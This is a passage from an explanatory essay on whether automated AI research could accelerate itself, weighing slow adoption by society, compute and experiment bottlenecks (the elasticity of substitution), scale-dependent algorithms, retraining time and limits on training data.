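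Better hardware could supply some of that labour. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) study feedback across several technologies as well as within software. Cunningham and colleagues describe their work as a general theory of innovation networks, in which discoveries in one field help research in others and a growing economy pays for more research. According to Tadepalli, they also examine how much the speed of automation matters.

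Feedback through hardware can make progress accelerate even when software feedback alone would not. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software quality doubles 0.7 times and chip performance doubles 0.5 times. Neither technology could sustain acceleration alone, since both figures are below 1. But the amount of machine labour depends on software quality multiplied by chip performance, so it doubles 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times, and progress accelerates.

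The conditions are demanding, however. The returns from the two fields must add up to more than 1, and AI has to automate chip research as well as software research. Since new chips take years to arrive, this wider loop is also slower than one confined to software. If people remain essential to any stage, they limit that stage, and automation has to raise the limit quickly enough. More hardware can make up for a shortage of machine labour, but not for a shortage of people who can do a task that machines cannot.

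A more radical objection is that past automation is a poor guide to general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that older machines took over tasks one by one, while modern AI can apply what it learns on one task to others. The post predicts that AI and robots will outperform people by about 2030 at any task that economic growth requires, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. Later bottlenecks would be things like energy rather than human labour.

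This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating from a century of automation by machines such as looms and tractors. If learning transfers between tasks, AI could take over the last few human tasks, which matter most in the formula, in quick succession. But the date depends on a forecast about robots for which the post gives little evidence. The elasticity would also still matter if energy or chips became the scarce input.

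Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate, from engineers' reports of their own speed-ups, that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% per point. Such reports are an unreliable measure of research output, since an engineer can write code faster without the company learning anything sooner. The estimate still fits the economists' view that AI now helps a great deal with some tasks while people limit the pace of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been rising, so the shortfall may not last.

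## The view that adoption by society is the slow step

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect society to take decades to hand over even the tasks that machines can do. Economists who study weak links focus instead on the tasks that machines cannot do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They count both as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean they expect little from it. They describe slow change as their median expectation and give no probabilities. They intend the argument to hold however fast AI methods improve. If they are right, even a successful software loop would not transform the economy quickly.

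### From a better model to a changed institution

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects into four stages. Suppose an AI company trains a model that reads accident reports better than earlier models. Someone then has to turn it into a product that works with an insurer's records. The insurer's staff have to learn when to trust the product and how to fit it into their work. Finally, the insurer has to change who may approve a claim, whom it hires and what it tells its regulator. In a conversation published by O'Reilly, Narayanan called this last stage the most time-consuming, because whole industries and sometimes laws have to adapt.

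A better model may make the product easier to build, but it does little to change habits or settle disputes about new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust figures on how many people have access to AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. Even if AI had doubled what people did in those hours, the gain would have been 3.5% at most.

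However, habits can sometimes change quickly when a product improves. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Use rose sharply within weeks once GPT-5 began switching to such models automatically, although this change only reduced what users had to do.

Adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, largely because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.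 One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on a doctor's own judgment that the patient had an infection.

Danger also slows down learning. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because each step had to be safe. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Narayanan and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Cotra says such delays arise because developers have to wait for failures to learn from and because people may refuse to be test subjects. Professional licensing can add further delay even when a system works.

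### The precedent of factory electrification

The usual precedent comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared the computer with the electric dynamo in 1990. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electricity raised measured productivity only slightly. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor often kept the shafts, the belts and a building designed around them, so they gained little.

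The larger gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory as a production line. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to find it by experiment. On this view, a company that uses AI to write its usual reports faster is like the owner who kept the belts, and it may gain much more by working out which reports it no longer needs.

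The comparison is weak in several places. Factory buildings and steam engines lasted for decades, and owners had good reason to wait until they wore out before replacing them, whereas AI runs on computers that most offices already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI capabilities reach users instantly, unlike earlier technologies, but think this has made adoption only slightly faster.

Unlike an electric motor, AI can also help a firm reorganise to use it. It can write the software that connects it to the firm's old systems, and it can train the staff. A sufficiently capable system could even do a job as it stands, with no reorganisation. New firms could build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change. Managers, regulators and customers would still have to agree, but the period of experimenting could be much shorter.

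Electric motors did much the same job in 1920 as in 1890, while AI models change every few months. This rapid change gives firms a stronger reason to adopt AI, but also a reason to wait, since work practices designed for this year's model may be out of date next year. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start does not mean AI will follow the same path as past technologies. Electrification is good evidence that a powerful technology can spend decades without much economic effect, but one case is not enough to predict how long AI will take.

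### How much firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025, and about 22% said yes to the same question in July 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in early 2031. But a bakery with one chatbot counts the same as a bank with thousands of agents, so the survey is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%. The survey relies on companies' own reports, and profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness because competition can force a firm to pass its savings on to customers.

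Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* reported early in 2026 that 80% of firms in a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research saw no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. In a Gallup poll from the last quarter of 2025, 38% of employees said their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same as in the previous quarter. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow".

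By contrast, the AI companies themselves have grown quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were mostly curious early users, and that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. But curiosity does not explain the companies' revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Reuters reported in August 2026, from a single source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion.

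AI revenue can grow rapidly while its effect on the economy stays small, at least for now. Revenue of $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of American GDP. But if revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach 9% of GDP three years later. If this growth continues, it is the best evidence against the view that adoption will take decades. It may not continue, because much of the money could come from a small group of heavy users such as programmers. Nathan Lambert, in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), still describes AI as a "rounding error in everyday life".

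### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers have taken up AI faster than almost anyone else, so their work gives an early indication of what happens after adoption. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that finish a task on their own.

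The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers in the comparison group would otherwise probably have been using AI privately. Developers may still have adopted AI just before a busy period, so the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI and confirmed that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

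The gains shrank at each step towards finished software:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = without them) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next step. At that elasticity, if the two had equal weights, unlimited code would raise output by only about 26%.

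Gains in use of the software were smaller still. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, modestly in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The new applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Only the second explanation involves slow adoption, and the data don't show which is correct.

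Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar gap by another method. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much faster people work, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's figure of more than 90%.

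### An AI company can be its own customer

An AI company can use its models for research before anyone else adopts them. It can do this without a finished product, sales staff or a professional licence. Its employees are unusually good with new software, and its managers can change its procedures themselves. Anthropic says its staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and worked with agents that could write whole files by 2025 and 2026. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that it reorganised its work in a few years, while similar changes in factories took decades. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Dean Ball predicted that automation would increase the leading companies' effective workforces from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

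The results from GitHub weaken this reply only a little. Human checks could hold back an AI company's research too, but the study did not cover companies' internal software. An AI company can also decide, perhaps unwisely, to drop a human review without outside permission, which a hospital usually cannot do.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will suddenly accelerate, but mostly for reasons unrelated to adoption. They argue that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Automated researchers trained on the same papers might make this worse. If so, the cause would be how AI companies do research, and faster adoption by hospitals or insurers would not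 fix it.

Their position on self-improvement has also become more qualified. In the 2025 guide, they say the argument holds even if AI improves itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. In a note, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects very different from past ones.

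So slow adoption by society is a weak reason to expect slow AI research, but a much better reason to expect the wider economy to lag behind it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same distinction, and suggests that better models probably won't easily remove the barriers to wider use. Cunningham and colleagues add that the lag could also occur because AI improves rapidly at the narrow skills useful in AI research but not much at other valuable work, which would leave firms with less to adopt.

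The evidence for a lag covers only a few years and mostly concerns tools that help people with part of a job. It is stronger evidence for a delay of years than for the "decades, not months or years" that Narayanan predicted in an interview with Yascha Mounk (2026). If AI research produced systems that could run whole firms, new firms run by those systems would not have to wait for existing firms to reorganise, though they would still need customers and legal permission.

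Some of AI's dangers may come sooner, as Charles Jones also expects. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), point out that an attacker can misuse AI without going through the slow changes an organisation has to make. They want governments to strengthen defences where security is often weak, such as in schools, hospitals and power grids.

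## Whether more thinking can replace experiments

An AI company can put agents to work on its research without waiting for hospitals or insurers to change, but the agents still need chips to test their ideas. If the company runs a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips, each gets a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Whether research then speeds up or stalls depends on how much better thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

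More thinking might replace many experiments. A good researcher discards weak ideas before testing them, tries the rest on small models, stops failing runs early and designs single runs to answer several questions. Human researchers rarely have time to do all this well. AI researchers could think for weeks about how to use each hour of chip time, and might then learn far more from the same chips.

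But machine learning is an experimental field. Many methods that should work don't, and some that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test an idea near full scale. More thinking can't greatly reduce the compute that test needs. Once a company had designed its experiments as well as anyone could, more researchers would add little, and progress would slow as the easy discoveries ran out.

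The disagreement is about σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. A fixed stock of chips caps the speed of research only if σ is below 1.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that period compared with researchers' pay. If labour and compute are easy to swap, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the equation

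ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute),

with a separate constant for each company. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Each 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee, which would make the two good substitutes.

They then changed the input. Perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and raw compute matters only because it pays for them. Whitfill and Wu measured the number of these near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. This adds one term to the equation:

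ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute).

The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and experiments are used in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

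An example with invented numbers shows how one extra term can reverse the answer. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies come to use 400 times as much of it per researcher. Then σ is log 400 ÷ log 10, or about 2.6. Now suppose the largest training runs also grew 400-fold. A near-frontier experiment needs 400 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 40 times as much as before relative to a researcher. Companies still run the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so σ is zero.

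The two estimates have very different consequences for the software loop. Whitfill and Wu worked out when progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, once AI can fully replace human researchers. Their conditions can be restated with r, the returns to research effort:

| σ between labour and experiment compute | Condition for progress to keep accelerating |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
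| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because, if ideas got easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. A σ below 1 would therefore rule out lasting acceleration, although research could still become several times faster before reaching the ceiling.

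### A ratio that nobody measured

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they estimated training compute from Epoch AI's database of released models and assumed that research compute was a third of that for every company in every year. This ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Epoch AI interprets the reports on OpenAI's spending differently. The reports listed $3 billion for training in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that the accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. It then used the size of the models and chip clusters to estimate that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million. Most of what OpenAI called training must therefore have been something else,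 such as trial runs or models that it never released. The 90% share for experiments cited in the opening section is based on this estimate. On this interpretation, Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one third is too low by a factor of nearly 30.

Final training runs also accounted for a minority of research computing costs at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used documents that the companies published when they went public. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of these costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent more than 20 times as much as either. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because they keep the chips busier than experiments do. The rest of the spending includes generating synthetic data as well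 as testing ideas.

A change over time in the ratio of training compute to research compute would bias σ, whereas the constant for each company would absorb a fixed error. There is evidence that the ratio changes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while its spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Under Whitfill and Wu's method, such a fall in training compute would count as a fall in research compute.

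The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so σ depends only on whether staff numbers moved with relative prices once training compute is taken into account. They barely did, which gives a σ near zero, but this isn't evidence of how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

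The first estimate uses better data but is less stable. It falls to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where a ceiling exists. They also point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ unchanged. The study therefore gives no usable value of σ, but it does show that the answer depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

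### The case for a weak bottleneck

Before this study, most people borrowed estimates of σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that a value this low would stop a software explosion before efficiency improved even tenfold, though they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note.

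The table shows how fast software would progress, compared with today, if the chips stayed fixed and labour and compute had equal weights. The speeds are calculated with the formula from the worked example in the opening section.

| Growth in research labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.0 | 20 | 316 |
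| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply ceilings on the speed of progress that seem too low. At 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about five times faster than a few thousand people do now. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. This is an informed intuition, but it is about the point in dispute, and someone with the opposite intuition could accept the low ceiling.

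The criticism of the manufacturing figure is more persuasive. Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. AI researchers can also learn far more from tiny models than a washing-machine factory can from building a tiny washing machine.

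Davidson adds that σ tends to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also concentrate on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better software for using an existing model. Any one approach that avoids the bottleneck would be enough, provided it could produce enough progress.

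Another objection is that an improvement which doubles the number of AI researchers on the same chips may also double the number of experiments on models of a given ability. Research effort would then double whatever σ is, which would remove the bottleneck even if labour and experiments were perfect complements. Progress would accelerate if r is above 1.

The sceptic answers that a company with better algorithms uses them to train a better model, rather than the same model with less computing, so an experiment near that model's size uses as much computing as before. Davidson replies that for ten years companies have enlarged their models faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments must have fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly, but apparently they have not. A company could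 also stop enlarging its models for a while and use its better algorithms to run experiments with less computing.

Overall, Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Davidson expects bottlenecks to matter little at first and a great deal later. The table only partly supports this, since the results for 0.83 and 1 already differ threefold at a thousand times the labour. The lower result is still a tenfold acceleration.

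### The returns to research when compute is an input

The estimates of r behind the case for a software explosion mostly ignore experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, these estimates overstate the case if software progress doesn't make experiments much cheaper. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated the size of this overstatement for Epoch AI in 2025.

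Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, use the number of published papers to measure research effort. This misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere. Language models, for instance, depend on a technique called residual connections that owes much to research on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate from OpenAI's own growth after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms in the field became about three times as efficient each year. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds and labour a weight of one-third. In natural logarithms,

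r = 1.1 ÷ (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This calculation counts the growth of compute as part of the effort. In a software explosion, compute would stay fixed and only labour would grow. If σ is 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's weight of one-third, which cuts it from 0.96 to about 0.3 and cuts the range for the three subfields to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. These values are all below 1, so progress would not keep accelerating. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough to keep progress accelerating.

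Ho and Whitfill based compute's weight of two-thirds on OpenAI's 2024 budget, in which research compute cost $1 billion and salaries $700 million. Those figures make compute's share 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation covers only research staff and includes their equity and a broader set of research costs, and Ho and Whitfill used a value in between. However, an input's share of spending equals its effect on output only in a competitive market, and the market for AI chips is not very competitive because Nvidia has such a large part of it.

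Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 includes a cut to r of a quarter for the lack of new experiment compute, while Ho and Whitfill cut r by two-thirds. With the larger cut, Davidson and Houlden's estimate would be about 0.5. The size of this one adjustment therefore determines whether their simulated explosion starts out accelerating or slowing down.

Ho and Whitfill's calculation still assumes that the cost of experiments stays the same as software improves. If experiments became cheaper as fast as AI researchers did, the cut by two-thirds would be unnecessary. Experiments of a fixed size would probably get cheaper this way, but near-frontier experiments would not, so it again matters how much small experiments can reveal.

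### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Researchers can rely on small experiments if a better method saves the same proportion of computing in a small model as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether past improvements did. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, they had cut it by a factor of only 7.9.

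Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one that required larger models. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023 models gives a factor of several hundred. They could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times by 2023, and attributed 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. In very small training runs, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 may amount to only about 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over a typical decade.

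This undermines part of Davidson's argument from history. Algorithms may have kept improving despite fewer near-frontier experiments largely because growing compute made the transformer, discovered in 2017, more valuable. That improvement would have come from more compute rather than new ideas, and would stop if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of progress depends entirely on the baseline. One series of increasingly large models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

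Discoveries of this kind are also hard to recognise early, since a method that will cut compute use by a factor of hundreds may look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the existing method. On this point, the study's own experiments are more encouraging than its conclusion. Its transformers had at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of modern models, yet comparing several small sizes was enough to show their growing advantage over LSTMs. An AI researcher could make the same comparison for thousands of candidate methods.

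Experiments on small models can mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Two years later, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow in equal proportion and that Kaplan's rules used too little data. Later studies traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. At those sizes the two rules work almost equally well, and the wrong one does noticeably worse only in much larger runs. Cleverer researchers might have avoided some of the errors, but the evidence that exposed the mistake came from bigger experiments.

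Gundlach and colleagues rely on a long extrapolation for their figures, and they concede that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Their analysis also leaves out everything after 2023, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers it rather likely that these newer methods also depend on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence.

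According to the same notes, the finding could support either side. It lowers the rate of progress to expect with fixed compute, but each increase in compute may also make new methods worth finding, and easier to find. Even a badly built transformer would now beat a good LSTM by a wide margin. A company that automated its research just after hugely expanding its compute might therefore have many undiscovered improvements within reach. This is possible, but nobody can measure how many improvements remain undiscovered, whereas the slower past rate has been measured.

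### Experiments that take months

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for its results. If each experiment takes ten days and depends on the one before, a chain of ten takes at least 100 days, however fast the researchers think. They can shorten this wait by running small experiments instead of near-frontier ones. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that its final training run lasted between 90 and 165 days.

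*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a research note that Forethought published in 2025, estimates how much retraining would slow such an explosion. Its simulation starts when AI takes over all the research, and compares an explosion in which each new generation of AI needs a full training run with one in which it does not. Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion with retraining lasts more than ten months when the initial run is 100 days and more than seven months when it is 30 days.

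As Eth and Davidson also concluded, retraining delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, though a company that used all its gains to train larger models would have to wait longer. This delay is separate from the shortage of compute, so one company could face both. Long training runs would stretch an explosion from a few months to about a year, whereas a σ well below 1 could prevent it altogether.

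### A test with random amounts of labour and compute

We can't determine σ from company records, because staff, chips, wages and model size all rose in the same few years, and each company chose its own mix of staff and chips. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the algorithms. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ.

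A full version would vary labour as well. Many similar teams would work on the same problem, such as reducing the computing needed to train a language model to a given accuracy. Some would get the standard number of researchers and chips, and others would get ten times the researchers, ten times the chips, or ten times both. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, teams with ten times the researchers and the standard chips should achieve about 3.2 times as much as the standard teams when σ is 1, about 1.8 times as much when σ is 0.5, and no more when σ is zero. Results from the teams with extra chips would test the assumption of equal weights.

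Such a trial is much easier now than it would have been in 2020, because an experimenter can increase the number of AI agents, or the time each spends thinking, without hiring anyone. But the result would apply only to today's agents, and better ones might learn more from each experiment. Repeating the trial with successive models would show whether σ rises as they improve.

The experimenters would also have to try each team's best methods in models far larger than the team had the computing power to train. Otherwise a team could win with a method that helps only small models, and the trial would miss the effect that matters most. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a test at full scale needs as much computing power as a frontier training run, which few organisations have. The AI companies could run it, but they would rather use the chips for research. A smaller trial, at a hundredth of that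 scale, would still show whether the teams with more thinking time choose methods that keep working in larger models.

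## Whether data will run short

A company with unlimited researchers and chips would still need something to train its models on. Language models learn from human text, from expert demonstrations and from feedback on their own attempts. Human text, such as web pages, books and published code, is cheap, but people have written only so much of it. Expert demonstrations are worked examples that companies pay doctors, lawyers or programmers to write. They are expensive, and people may struggle to write useful ones for AI systems that are better at the work than they are. Feedback comes from letting a model try a task and checking the result. A model can make as many attempts as the chips allow, but the attempts teach it something only if someone or something can check them. (Robots also need records of movement and touch, which are much scarcer than text.)

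### The supply of human text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast when public text would run short, and they later updated the forecast with figures for 2024. They estimated that the part of the web that search engines index holds about 510 trillion tokens (95% range 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). They judged only 10% to 40% of this good enough to train on, but thought that training on the same text several times could increase its effective size up to fivefold. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

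The largest training sets then held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion in a little over four years. After allowing for limits on computing, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock would be used up between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028. The date would come about a year earlier if companies "overtrained" their models fivefold. An overtrained model is smaller than the ideal for its training compute and is trained on more text, which makes it cheaper to run afterwards.

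Two of these assumptions now look wrong. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, companies overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times. At that upper end, training takes ten times as much text as efficient training with the same compute, which would bring the shortage forward by more than two and a half years if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year. On the other hand, training runs have grown less steadily than the forecast assumed, which could delay the shortage. GPT-5, for example, used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI and Google did not report the size of the training sets even for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stock is left. In September 2026, the twenty-two researchers who warned of an intelligence explosion still expected internet text to grow too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress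 past 2028.

More text of the same kind would be hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing full time would write about 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Social media and private messages hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Models can write any amount of text, but models trained repeatedly on such text can lose the variety of human writing. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can throw out the wrong answers.

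### Feedback from attempts that can be checked

OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, o1, on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check. This method is called reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Suppose a company wants to train a model to fix bugs. It gives the model a faulty program and the tools to read, edit and run it. The model makes 64 separate attempts at a fix. A grader, usually another program, tests each attempt and scores it 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

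Suppose four attempts work, so the average score is about 0.06. In a simple version of the method, the training algorithm subtracts this average from each score, which gives the successes +0.94 and the failures −0.06. It then adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the others slightly less likely, so nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug.

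If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter in 2026, report that developers want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, a model has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 6% at a success rate of 0.1%. Developers may discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. So although the model produces its own training signal, it needs a continual supply of new tasks at the right difficulty.

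Somebody has to build these tasks and the environments in which the model attempts them. Barber and Denain put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 for a task, about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website and around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of the website copies. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. That budget is small compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI is projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

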